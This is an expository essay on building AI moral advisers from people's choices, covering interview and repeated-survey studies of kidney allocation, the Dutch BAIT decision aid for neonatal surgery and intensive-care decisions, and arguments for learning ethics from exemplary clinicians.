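The surveys record which patient someone picked but not why. To learn people's reasons, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 lay people in the United States between January and July 2024 for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which patient features should matter, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. The interviewers designed the first pair to set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from the earlier surveys, where people had found them hard.

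Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and one said that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some worked down a ranking of features, such as one who compared years of life first and looked at dependants only if the years were close. Another gave each patient a point for every feature in their favour, then gave extra weight to dependants and years of life. For some, the value of one feature depended on another. Two participants said that dependants matter only if they are young or the patient is young.

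The interviewers showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies, and many said that weighing features and adding up the weights was closest to their own. They could say which features weighed more but not by how much. People may therefore think that a Bradley–Terry model describes how they decide, even when they have just described a rule that the model cannot express.

Four participants changed their minds during their interviews. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two others revised their view of whether dependants matter. A model fitted to all of such a person's answers would average their old view with their new one. If the later view is their considered judgement, the earlier answers are poor training data for an adviser.

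Six participants expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their answer. In a survey, these hesitant answers would have looked the same as confident ones.

Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One hoped that a computer could do "the cold math" and spare people the guilt. Others feared errors, bias against marginalised groups or a loss of empathy. A participant who worried about how AI would rank priorities said, "They don't think like me." The interviews show that people reach the same choice in different ways, but 20 volunteers for an online interview are not enough to establish how common any of these attitudes or methods are.

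### Matching choices and matching reasons

A model can predict almost perfectly which patient someone would choose to receive a kidney without capturing their reasons. To capture those reasons, it must use the considerations that influenced the person and combine them as the person did.

Suppose Dr Maas really gives 1.2 points to any patient with children, however many there are. In a survey where patients have zero, one or two children, the closest straight line to her rule is 0.6 per child. Her rule and the line give the same score difference between a patient with no children and one with two. Compare patient A, who has one child and would gain 25 years, with patient B, who has two children and would gain 20. With 0.8 per decade as before, her own rule puts A ahead by 3.2 to 2.8, while the fitted model puts B ahead by 2.8 to 2.6. The model will predict most of her choices correctly, since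 disagreements like this one arise only when the patients' scores are close, but here it would favour B because of the second child, which she doesn't believe should decide the case.

Even the right weights would not show why a feature matters to her. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants used past drinking to predict whether a patient would take care of the new kidney, while others held patients accountable for it. Two people with these different reasons could give drinking the same weight and make the same choice in every pair of the survey. If they then learn that a patient has been sober for three years, the person predicting future care should largely drop the penalty, but the person holding the patient accountable may keep it. Learning that the patient had no way of knowing the risk gives the second person a reason to relent, but may not give the first one. The original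 survey cannot distinguish these two people, but cases like those of Hosseini and colleagues could, because they vary whether the patient stopped the behaviour after diagnosis and whether the patient knew about the danger.

Cousins and colleagues tried to bring the model closer to the person's method. Their model uses a curve, learned from the person's choices, to convert each feature into points. The curve can be a straight line, a step or a line that flattens out, and it can change with the value of one other feature. The model then combines the points to compare the two patients. In one participant's model, a first dependant mattered much more than a second, and extra decades of life counted only when the patient had no dependants. The ordinary logistic model captured neither pattern but was nearly as accurate for this participant, at 76 per cent against 78. Averaged over all participants,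 the new model scored 90 per cent in both studies, and the logistic model 90 and 89.

Accuracy therefore gives little guidance on which model correctly represents the person's reasons. Cousins and colleagues also created artificial decision-makers whose rules they knew, and for these the new model recovered steps that the logistic model had smoothed over. With a real participant, there is no known rule to compare the curve with. The person's own account can help, but it may leave out considerations that influenced them without their noticing. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews could not detect such omissions.

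A moral adviser has to match the user's reasons as well as her choices. A film recommendation is good if the viewer likes the film, but moral advice has no such outcome to check it against. The user has to judge the advice by the reasons the adviser shows her, and she can't do that if those reasons aren't her own. She may also meet patients unlike any in the survey, and two models that agreed on every past case can give opposite advice about them.

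Researchers have yet to test with users whether people would understand the learned curves or accept them as their own. Dr Maas could start comparing the models with her own views without reading a curve. The adviser could find pairs of patients on which the straight-line model and the step model disagree, such as the patients with one child and two, and ask her to choose and explain why. Her answer would show which model fits her better. It would also let her decide whether a second child should count.

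## What happens when the same people are asked again

A model of Dr Maas's past choices can advise her only if she would choose in much the same way next week. Researchers can test this by mixing the same few pairs of patients into successive survey sessions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this with 404 people in *Moral Change or Noise?*, and participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair.

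### Two measures of stability

The participants were again lay people who signed up online. Of the 1,410 who took part, the analysis covers only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session took about 22 minutes, and the sessions were about two days apart. In each one, participants compared 60 pairs of kidney patients on eight features. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and the two patients in a new random order so that people wouldn't recognise the pair.

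In the two easiest of these pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The next two pairs had two features favouring each patient and no difference in the other four. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. For example, patient A had waited longer, could work more hours, had no convictions and was of normal weight. Patient B was underweight and had two convictions for violent crimes, but had four children rather than two, would gain 15 years of life rather than ten, didn't drink, and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

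Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer when shown the same case repeatedly. If Dr Maas sees the hard pair ten times and picks A eight times, her response stability for it is 0.8. The 6 to 20 per cent in the study is the share of times a person gave any other answer, averaged over participants.

Those percentages make people look steadier than they are. Dr Maas's ten answers form 45 pairs, and 16 of those pairs contain one A and one B, so two of her answers picked at random will disagree 36 per cent of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for all ten would score 0.62 on average, because one patient usually comes out ahead by luck. A score of 0.8 is therefore about midway between coin-tossing and perfect stability.

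A person could answer the six repeated pairs the same way every time and still start to weigh other patients differently. To detect this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each session's 60 answers. They used the models to predict choices for 10,000 random pairs, counted how often the predictions from two sessions matched, and corrected for the matches that chance would produce:

model stability = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

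If the two models' predictions match on 80 per cent of pairs and chance would give 50 per cent, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the models always predict the same choice, and 0 means they match no more often than chance.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so two models would differ somewhat even if the person hadn't changed. This imprecision doesn't explain the decline, because sessions were the same length regardless of the gap between them. But the study lasted two weeks at most, and nobody knows how much a doctor's weights change over a career.

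### How personal a personal model is

The earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues had fewer participants but up to ten sessions. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. In the second of the study's two surveys, only five participants gave the same answers every time.

Boerstler and colleagues also compared random forests fitted to different sessions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of cases, and models of different people agreed on about 73 per cent. Two models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed on about 89 per cent.

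The simulated person sets a practical ceiling, because one session's answers do not fully determine a random forest and even somebody who never changed would get two slightly different models. The floor of 73 per cent is high because most people agree about the easy pairs and share many views about the rest. Real individuals scored seven points above the floor and nine below the ceiling. A model from one of Dr Maas's sessions would therefore resemble a model of a stranger nearly as closely as it resembled a model from her own next session. The nine-point gap below the ceiling could come from a change in her rule or from mistakes in applying the same rule.

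More data from the same person should help, because slips then cancel out. The individual models that predicted about 90 per cent of choices in this study were each based on at least 300 answers. Personal information also helped in the larger study. Two kinds of personal neural network had lower error rates than a GPT-2 language model that Keswani and colleagues fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, so a modern language model might have narrowed the gap.

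### Unstable people are harder to predict

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on both measures. This gave 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and about 50 in each of the mixed groups. One of the personal neural networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both than for people stable on both. For the GPT-2 model, the difference was 5 percentage points.

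Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because the held-out answers contain the same kinds of slips as the training answers. If Dr Maas picks A eight times out of ten, a model that always predicts A will be wrong twice, even though A is her usual verdict. For people whose answers are unstable, a model with a high error rate may therefore still be a fair guide to what they usually think.

Prediction error that grows over time is a better sign of real change. If someone's answers varied randomly around a fixed rule, a model trained on their first session would predict the second and fifth sessions equally well. For the people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the further ahead they predicted. For models trained on the second session, the increase was too uncertain to rule out chance. Either these participants' weights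 were changing or they were answering less carefully as the study went on.

### Why answers change

People may change their answer when a pair is a close call. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose weights never change will still pick either patient about half the time if the two totals are nearly equal. Consistent with this, Keswani and colleagues estimated each participant's weights from the pairs that were not repeated and found that responses were less stable when the two patients' totals were closer. Responses were also less stable among people who spread their weight over more features. Participants tended to disagree with one another on the same pairs where individuals changed their answers.

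The interviews by Keswani and colleagues suggest that this can happen when people find a tie-breaker on the spot, since they may find a different one two days later. The interviewees split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on two of the pairs on which Boerstler and colleagues' participants had wavered. In one of these pairs, patient A had a dependant and would gain ten years of life, while patient B had no dependants and would gain 20. One participant, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose B for the extra years. Another thought the good and bad points cancelled out and chose A based on time on the waiting list.

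Simplification may also have caused some answers to change, but it cannot account for most of the changes. Participants whose answers to the repeated pairs were unsteady went on using many features. Those whose answers were steady came to rely on fewer features from session to session and gave more weight to their most important one. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have grown tired and stopped looking at the whole form, or may have worked out what they cared about by making choices.

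The steadiest participants may have been relying partly on a shortcut. Participants who finished all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them. The steadiest participants' scores differed most from the importance of the features in their fitted models, probably because they said they were influenced by features they had hardly used. If they still believed those features mattered, their later choices had drifted away from their own principles. However, the difference between groups was of borderline statistical significance, and participants' rankings of the features showed no such difference.

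Inattention probably explains some of the rest. People whose answers and models were both unstable responded faster than people with unstable answers but stable models, which suggests that the first group thought less about each pair. Their models' weights also changed a lot, although the study's measure of this change adds up the changes from every session and so can only rise.

Inattention is a poor general explanation for the unstable answers. Participants whose answers were less stable tended to take longer to respond, as Boerstler and colleagues also found, whereas someone clicking at random would usually be quick. Keswani and colleagues had also removed sessions with failed attention checks and answers that took unusually long, so people who left partway through a question are unlikely to have produced the pattern. Slow, unstable answers seem more likely to come from people struggling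 with a hard choice.

A person's answer can also depend on the cases they saw just before. Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, gave 179 people a dilemma about a bridge several times, raising and lowering the number of lives at stake. Most gave consistent answers. About a quarter either switched at some threshold or gave answers that depended on the sequence of numbers they had already seen. Switching at a threshold is reasonable because the number of lives is relevant, but an effect of sequence is harder to defend. It would look like scatter in a survey that presented the cases in random order.

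### Slips and changes of mind

Suppose that Dr Maas marks kidney patients down for past drinking in January but not in March. She may have been distracted, got into the habit of skipping that line of the form, or concluded that addiction is an illness and nobody should be denied a kidney for it. Her record of choices would look the same in all three cases, but an adviser should ignore the change if she was distracted and learn from it if she changed her mind.

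The order of a person's answers can help show why they changed, but response stability ignores it. Five choices of A followed by five of B score 0.5, and so do ten choices that alternate between A and B, even though the first sequence looks like a change of mind and the second like indecision. Timing can also help, since moral learning is unlikely to be the reason someone gives two different answers to the same question within 22 minutes. Response stability counts those changes together with changes between sessions.

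Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested directly whether people had reasons for changing their answers. They asked 288 people, mostly in the UK, about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, and again about a week later. About half of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed from one side of the scale to the other, moving 3.6 points on average. The researchers then brought 241 participants back for a third round.

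Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a change made for reasons should last. Instead, people who had reversed a rating between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change. Only 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it with someone, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that most changes had not come from reasons.

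The first of these results is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose someone leans 80 to 20 towards one answer and decides afresh each week. If their first two answers differ, the second is equally likely to be their usual answer or their unusual one. The chance that their third answer differs from the second is therefore the average of 20 and 80 per cent, which is half, and the same is true for any other lean. So if answers varied only by chance, half of all reversals would reverse again the following week. In the study, 12 per cent of all ratings reversed between the last two rounds. Combined with the fivefold odds, this implies that only about a third of the earlier reversals reversed again. The calculation is rough, partly because ratings could also move to the midpoint, but it suggests that some reversals were chance variation and others were changes that lasted at least another week.

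A change can last without being an improvement, since a habit of skipping part of the form would last too. The small number of reported changes of mind doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, people often have poor insight into how they reach their judgements. It seems fair to say that reasons explain a minority of changed answers over a week or two, and that nobody can identify those answers from the choices alone.

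### Which answer should an adviser follow?

An adviser built on Dr Maas's January answers would continue to mark drinkers down. The argument for using early answers is that people may deliberate most carefully at the start, before a long series of cases tires them or teaches them shortcuts. But people also give their first answers before they have had any practice. In the study of dilemmas, the correlation between rounds rose from 0.66 for the first two to 0.74 for the last two, so people became more consistent as the cases grew familiar, though some may simply have remembered their earlier answers. The greater danger is entrenchment, because the adviser will keep recommending that Dr Maas penalise drinkers even if she now thinks that was wrong.

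Following the March answers avoids that, and it suits anyone who forms their views by working through cases. Modellers can already give recent choices more weight, but the latest choice may not be the most considered. If Dr Maas made the March decisions during a run of night shifts, the adviser would learn to ignore whatever she had stopped paying attention to. It would also treat a bad habit she had slipped into gradually as progress.

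Averaging works well when a person's underlying view has stayed the same, because slips in opposite directions cancel out, as they did in Goldberg's models of psychologists. When the view has changed, the average can be a view the person never held. If each daily drink took 0.3 off a patient's score in January and nothing in March, the averaged model takes off 0.15. Dr Maas has no reason to defend that figure, though she might defend either of the original two.

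Before averaging, a modeller also has to ask whether an unstable answer expresses a view at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss this problem in the human ratings used to train chatbots. They accept that someone who picks one option in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference, which a model can reasonably learn. But the same percentage could come from someone who has no view, or who is reacting to the wording or the order of the options. They recommend excluding answers that express no view, or giving them less weight, and fixing the question when it is at fault. For 18.6 per cent of the prompts in their data, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

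A chatbot developer can drop an erratic rater and still use the others, but a personal adviser for Dr Maas learns only from her answers, so fewer of them can be discarded. Her unstable answers will also cluster in the hard cases, which are the ones she wants help with. A model trained only on her steady answers would make its most confident predictions about the patients she never hesitated over.

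The remaining option is to show her both answers and ask which one she stands by, and why. Keswani and colleagues favour something close to this, arguing that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices. Asking can show whether the distraction or the conclusion about addiction changed her answer, which no analysis of her choices could do. However, she may invent a reason for whichever answer she prefers today, and the question may itself change her mind, as explaining their choices did for some of the interviewees. Philosophers also dispute whether her present self has the authority to overrule her earlier one.

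Those drawbacks seem acceptable, because when Dr Maas sees that she has disagreed with herself and then gives an answer with a reason, that answer is closer to a considered judgement than either of her original choices. She could not do this for every inconsistency, so the adviser might average answers that flip back and forth and ask her only about changes that persist. Sometimes she will still be unable to choose after seeing both answers. The adviser should then report that she has no settled view about these two patients, even if the formula gives one of them a 55 per cent chance of being her choice.

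## The Dutch decision aid built from doctors' choices

When Dr Maas has no settled view about a patient, she may want to know what her colleagues would do, but she can't ask them all at three in the morning. The Dutch company Councyl developed a decision aid for this situation. Its method, behavioural artificial intelligence technology (BAIT), fits a model to the choices of a panel of experts and estimates what share of the panel would recommend each option in a new case. Researchers have applied it to decisions about whether to operate on premature babies with a severe bowel disease and whether to continue life support in intensive care.

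Caspar Chorus, a professor of choice behaviour at Delft University of Technology, founded Councyl with Nicolaas Heyning and Hubert Linssen. Economists had long used choice models to forecast what large groups of consumers would buy, and Chorus applied them to small groups of experts. "We are using an old hammer in a new way," he told Diemel in *Smart software assistant knows what your colleagues would do*, a profile published by the university. The university's holding company invested in Councyl. Councyl's founders or employees also co-wrote all the BAIT papers discussed here and supervised both student theses, so none of this evidence is independent of the company.

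### How the aid produces its percentage

Two to four experts first define the decision and list the criteria that might affect it, with a range for each. The modellers decide whether each criterion's effect must be linear. Software then selects a small set of invented cases, 25 or 35 in the hospital studies, in which the criteria conflict, so that each answer reveals as much as possible about how much each criterion matters. A larger panel judges the cases, and a logistic model like the ones in the kidney studies finds the weights that best fit their answers. As ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues explain in *BAIT* (2021), the resulting percentage is the probability that an expert picked at random from the panel would give that recommendation. Green and red shading shows which features of the case raised or lowered the percentage.

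The experts never have to explain their choices. Ten Broeke and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people find it hard to say why they made a moral decision. But as in the kidney studies, the weights don't include the experts' reasons.

### Surgery or comfort care for premature babies

Necrotising enterocolitis destroys part of the bowel, mostly in very premature babies. If the bowel perforates, or the baby keeps getting worse despite treatment, only surgery can prevent death. Up to half of the babies die during or soon after the operation, and most survivors have lasting problems with digestion or development. Doctors therefore have to decide whether to advise the parents to choose surgery or comfort care, which relieves suffering but ends in death.

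In the 2021 pilot, four senior doctors at the University Medical Center Groningen chose 14 criteria, and 15 doctors decided whether to recommend surgery for 35 invented babies. The model's percentage for a case differed by an average of 4.5 percentage points from the share of doctors who had recommended surgery, though the team had fitted the model to these same cases. The model allowed some criteria to have uneven effects, and the effect of the parents' wishes was very uneven. A change from wanting comfort care to being in doubt added 1.7 to the score for surgery, while a change from doubt to wanting surgery added only another 0.4. Apparently these doctors gave a lot of weight to a wish for comfort care, but little to whether parents were in doubt or wanted surgery.

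The model from the national experiment no longer showed this pattern. Van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues (2023), in *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*, invited 109 specialists from all the Dutch neonatal centres to judge 35 cases. Sixty-two took part: 45 neonatologists (doctors who specialise in newborns), 16 paediatric surgeons and a physician assistant. They recommended surgery in 59 per cent of their answers. To keep the model easy to read, the team gave every criterion a straight-line effect, so each step in the parents' wishes now added the same 0.65.

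The brain scan mattered most. The score rose by 1.40 when the prognosis went from poor to intermediate and by another 1.40 when it went from intermediate to good, so the scan could add up to 2.80. That is 20 per cent of about 13.7, the sum of the largest possible effects of all 14 criteria. The team calls this share the criterion's relative importance. It depends partly on the ranges the designers picked. If the heaviest hypothetical babies had weighed 800 grams instead of 1,500, birth weight would have looked less important, even if the doctors had valued it just as much.

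*Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* (Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues, 2025) gives these shares for the whole national panel and for its 17 Groningen doctors.

| Criterion | Groningen panel (%) | National panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scan | 16 | 20 |
| Birth weight | 16 | 13 |
| Length of pregnancy | 13 | 10 |
| Parents' wishes | 10 | 9 |
| Stability of circulation | 9 | 11 |
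| Other congenital conditions | 8 | 10 |
| The remaining eight criteria | 29 | 26 |

The baby's sex, its growth since birth and the doctor's estimate of the parents' ability to care for a disabled child had no statistically significant effect in the national model. The last of these only just missed significance, so the experiment does not rule out a small effect. Many people would be relieved if there were none, since an effect would mean letting a child die because of a doctor's opinion of the parents.

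Surgeons recommended surgery in 62 per cent of their answers and neonatologists in 57 per cent. Surgeons also gave more weight to the stability of the circulation, 15 per cent of the total compared with 10 per cent for neonatologists. Van Varsseveld and colleagues suggest that surgeons think more about whether the baby will survive the operation and neonatologists more about later disability. Among the four largest centres, the share of recommendations for surgery ranged from 53 to 63 per cent, but one or two doctors could account for much of that difference, because two of the centres had only seven doctors each in the comparison.

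The paper concludes that Dutch specialists have a broadly harmonious set of values, but its data support only the narrower claim that the centres' averages are similar. If two doctors in the same centre hold opposite views, those views will cancel out in the centre's average.

### Forty real decisions

Verhoeven and colleagues then compared the aid with what doctors in Groningen had done. They took all 20 suitable babies who had received comfort care between 2012 and 2022 and the 20 most recent of the 71 who had had surgery. Four senior doctors filled in the criteria from the files. For the babies who had surgery, the Groningen model gave a median of 95 per cent in favour of surgery and the national model gave 97. For those who received comfort care, the Groningen median was 46 per cent and the national median was 68.

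To turn the percentages into advice, the team looked for the cutoff at which the model was equally accurate for both groups of babies. With a cutoff of 76 per cent, the Groningen model matched 34 of the 40 decisions, or 85 per cent. The national model, with a cutoff of 89 per cent, matched 32, or 80 per cent. The team chose both cutoffs using the same 40 babies, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

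The high cutoffs are more informative than the accuracy. If a simple majority of the panel had been enough, the national model's output would have counted as advice to operate on at least 15 of the 20 babies who received comfort care. A doctor who saw "68 per cent" on the screen would probably take it as a vote for surgery, but Groningen's doctors had chosen comfort care for every baby in this sample whom the model scored below 70 per cent.

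Part of the gap comes from local habits, since the Groningen doctors had recommended surgery less often than the others in the national experiment. Parents' wishes probably explain another part. At these cutoffs, one or both models failed to match the real decision for nine babies, and in six of those cases the doctors had done what the parents wanted. Parents' wishes seem to have had more influence on real decisions than on the invented cases, and the straight-line weight may have hidden some of that influence.

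Verhoeven and colleagues consider leaving the parents' wishes out of the model. They note that four babies had surgery against the advice of at least one model, and three of them died. Four cases are too few to support a conclusion, and a death after surgery does not prove that it was wrong to try. The fourth baby, for whom both models had advised comfort care, survived and had normal cognitive development at age two.

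One of the nine babies weighed less than 500 grams and had severe sepsis and a shortage of platelets that transfusions did not correct. The parents wanted surgery, but the doctors refused. The Groningen model gave 87 per cent for surgery and the national model gave 94 per cent, because the form had no adequate way to record the sepsis or the platelet shortage. A model of a clinician's judgement misses this kind of exception, and modelling 62 clinicians did not prevent that here.

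The form also lets in some of the variation between doctors that the model is supposed to remove, because doctors must judge whether the brain scan indicates a "poor", "intermediate" or "good" prognosis. In the national model, each step up this scale multiplies the odds of a recommendation for surgery by about four. If the aid shows 60 per cent to a doctor who rates a scan intermediate, it will show 86 per cent to a colleague who rates the same scan good. In the Groningen comparison, the doctors filling in the form also had files that recorded how each baby had fared, which may have influenced their ratings, as acknowledged in the paper.

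The study did not test how the aid affects doctors' decisions or confidence, because doctors had made all 40 decisions without it. The only figures on confidence come from the pilot, reported in ten Broeke's (2020) master's thesis, *A new approach to artificial intelligence for decision support*. Less experienced doctors were on average 69 per cent confident in their answers to the invented cases, and more experienced doctors 78 per cent. If less confident people defer more readily, less experienced doctors might be more likely to defer to the aid. Verhoeven and colleagues planned a further study in several Dutch centres, in which each doctor would enter the criteria separately before the decision was made.

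### Life support in two Amsterdam hospitals

The intensive care model introduced at the start is also a BAIT model. It predicts whether doctors would continue life support, continue it for a trial week or withdraw it. Thoral and colleagues invited 75 doctors to judge 25 invented patients, and 36 judged all of them. Age had the largest effect, followed by the patient's or family's values, the expected damage to heart and lungs, and frailty. Each 15-year increase in age divided the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing by about six. If the patient would most likely find the expected disability unacceptable, the odds fell by a factor of about 27.

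The forecast of how much longer a patient would need intensive care had no clear effect on the doctors' choices, although the doctors who designed the experiment had expected it to matter. Thoral and colleagues suggest that doctors know such forecasts are unreliable and discount them. The forms named no disease, so they may also have given the doctors too little information to interpret the forecast.

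The two hospitals did not differ significantly, overall or on any single criterion. With fewer than 20 doctors from each, the study could have missed a modest difference. TU Delft reports that doctors from the same two institutions found minor differences in an earlier BAIT study of which covid patients to admit to intensive care.

Rank made more difference than workplace. The ten fellows, who were still training in intensive care, gave frailty much more weight than the 26 qualified specialists did. Most of the fellows' other weights were larger too. Larger weights in a logistic model can mean that people answered more predictably rather than that they valued things differently, because random answers shrink every weight towards zero. Frailty still stands out, because the fellows' weight for it when choosing between continuing and withdrawing was more than four times the specialists'. But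 the fellows' model fits 26 numbers to 250 answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### A panel's model and one doctor's model

A model of Dr Maas alone would copy her quirks, and nothing in her record would show that they are unusual. If she is unusually strict about age, a more lenient colleague on a panel largely offsets that. Pooling their choices also eases the shortage of data that comes with modelling one doctor.

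Averaging doctors' choices doesn't remove a tendency that the whole panel shares. Thoral and colleagues mention that in similar experiments, members of the public chose to withdraw life support more often than doctors and nurses did. Perhaps the public underestimates how well people adapt to disability, or clinicians find it too hard to stop. A larger panel of doctors would not reveal this gap or help to explain it, so the paper recommends testing the model with the public and with patients' associations.

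A large majority is some evidence that an option is right, provided the doctors judge better than chance and make their mistakes independently. If each of 17 doctors had a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 80 per cent of the time. But doctors on one ward have often trained together and read the same studies. If all 17 relied on the same outdated survival figures, their majority would be no more reliable than any one of them.

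The percentage estimates how many specialists would choose an option, not how likely that option is to be right, because the model is fitted only to choices, without using outcomes or a moral standard. For the Groningen babies who received comfort care, the typical figure was a minority for surgery with the local panel and a two-thirds majority with the national one, but what was best for those babies cannot have depended on who had filled in a survey. The figure also changes with the parents' wishes. If the national model gives 40 per cent for surgery when the parents want comfort care, it gives 56 per cent for the same baby when they are in doubt and 71 per cent when they want surgery. Verhoeven and colleagues hope that doctors will use the aid when counselling parents. Parents who lean towards comfort care would then hear that most specialists agree with them, when part of that agreement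 is a response to their own wishes.

A single percentage also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. Sixty per cent for surgery could mean that six doctors in ten would always operate on such a baby and four never would, or that all of them are undecided. The Amsterdam model cannot distinguish these cases because it gives every doctor in the panel the same weights. Dr Maas would want to know which it is, because she can ask each side for its reasons if her colleagues are divided by conviction, but there may be no firm view to consult if they are all unsure.

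The inventors of BAIT recognised that a panel's errors could pass into later decisions, and called this "bias carryover". Ten Broeke and colleagues propose choosing the panel carefully, making it large enough that one person's misjudgement has little effect, and having a surgeon and a neonatologist judge the cases together. Working in pairs may catch slips, but it also makes the answers less independent. The researchers also distinguish guidelines, which set out what a doctor should do, from BAIT, which predicts what her peers would do. The distinction is correct, but a tired doctor may overlook it when she sees a figure of 91 per cent.

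It becomes harder to keep once the aid starts learning from real decisions, as its developers intend. Entrenchment could then affect a whole profession, not just one doctor, and a dissenter's view could disappear from the model before anyone had answered it.

Dr Maas could use both kinds of model to compare her own judgements with her colleagues'. Suppose her own model gives 73 per cent for withdrawing treatment and the panel's gives 30. Withdrawing would be normal for her but out of step with her colleagues. She would have good reason to look for the cause, which might be a bias of hers or something she has understood and they haven't. Thoral and colleagues also point out that many medical societies, and the law linked to their rules, use the professional standard to determine when treatment is futile. One doctor's habits cannot set that standard. A survey majority does not set it either,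 but it is at least evidence of what the profession accepts.

### Use in hospitals and the users' autonomy

Neither hospital aid appears to be in routine use in 2026. Thoral and colleagues describe a working web page but no use of it with real patients. The Groningen aid is still being researched, according to *Rosa Verhoeven*, UMCG's profile of the researcher who led the comparison with real decisions. Work on an international version has begun with another choice experiment, and ESPR's *Invitation to participate in choice experiment about surgical NEC* (2023) mentioned a decision tool only as a possible later step. Councyl sells the method elsewhere. Diemel said the company had about ten paying customers and could serve organisations such as mortgage and benefits providers.

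The main source on what users think of the aid is *The Human in Command* (Yildiz, 2021), a master's thesis that surveyed people at two hospitals and a consulting firm. Yildiz counts users as morally autonomous if they keep the responsibility and the authority to supervise both the situation and the system. Most respondents felt fairly autonomous when using BAIT, but they rated the importance of autonomy even higher, so the aid fell somewhat short of what they wanted. The survey had too few respondents to validate the questionnaire. Feeling autonomous is also weak evidence of being autonomous, because a doctor who had gradually come to defer to the aid's percentage might report the same feeling.

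Ten Broeke describes a trade-off between the autonomy of individual doctors and that of the profession. A doctor may feel bound by the aid's figure and lose some freedom, but doctors as a group may gain some because they can show patients, managers or courts how the profession weighs such cases. When the thesis appeared, it was not yet known whether doctors would accept this trade-off.

How much freedom users keep depends on what the organisation does with the percentage. Chorus told Diemel that in a power station the software might replace a valve without asking anyone if at least nine experts in ten would agree. He did not suggest this for hospitals, where he wants the doctor to remain free to ignore the figure. In the Groningen data, such a rule would have chosen surgery for three of the babies who received comfort care, because the national model gave more than 90 per cent for surgery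 in each case. One was the baby with sepsis, the parents of another wanted comfort care, and the parents of the third had told the doctors that they did not want their child to suffer.

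## Clinicians as moral exemplars and what their records contain

Dr Maas can see from a panel's percentage what her colleagues would choose, but it gives her no reason to think they choose well. One response is to learn only from doctors who choose well. Hindocha and Badea (2021) argue in *Moral exemplars for the virtuous machine* that AI in healthcare should take its ethics from exemplary clinicians. If they are right, a doctor's record could be worth following as a moral guide, provided the doctor deserves imitation and the record captures what was good about her decisions.

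### The case for learning from exemplars

Hindocha and Badea start from virtue ethics, which is concerned first with the character of the person acting. Aristotle's model is the *phronimos*, a person of practical wisdom who has made good conduct second nature through practice. Hindocha and Badea prefer virtue ethics to theories based on duties or consequences because clinicians' duties conflict. A doctor owes the patient in her consulting room all the time he needs, and owes the same to everybody in the waiting room. Philosophers have never agreed on the right answers to such conflicts, and Hindocha and Badea know of no formula that settles them, so they turn to people who judge well.

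They also think virtue ethics suits machine learning, because a learning system can pick up patterns from examples, much as a medical student learns by watching an experienced doctor. The system can start imitating before anyone has written rules or worked out a full theory of right action.

They admit that the machine could never finish learning, because it could replace its human exemplars only if it acted well in every present and future clinical situation, and new treatments keep creating new dilemmas. They also accept that a system built on rules or consequences would depend on clinicians' experience too, so the clinician's importance doesn't rest on virtue ethics alone. They share a worry about patients' values. If most patients in the data chose more chemotherapy, the system may steer someone who would rather have comfort care towards more chemotherapy.

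Virtue ethics also creates a difficulty that they don't discuss. Aristotle's wise person does the right thing for the right reasons, but a set of past decisions contains only what people did. One doctor may continue treatment out of compassion and another because she dreads talking to the family, and both decisions are recorded in the same way.

### Choosing the exemplars

Hindocha and Badea want machines to imitate "those we consider to be good agents", but they give no procedure for finding them. Suppose a hospital has to pick ten of its intensive care doctors. It needs a moral standard to choose them, before the machine has learned one. If it picks those whose patients survive most often, it has already decided that survival matters more than a peaceful death. A vote among colleagues would favour doctors who share the unit's customs. If ethicists choose, the machine learns the ethicists'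 standard. Hindocha and Badea suggest that confidence in clinicians can grow through repeated success, but people who disagree about when to stop life support also disagree about what counts as success.

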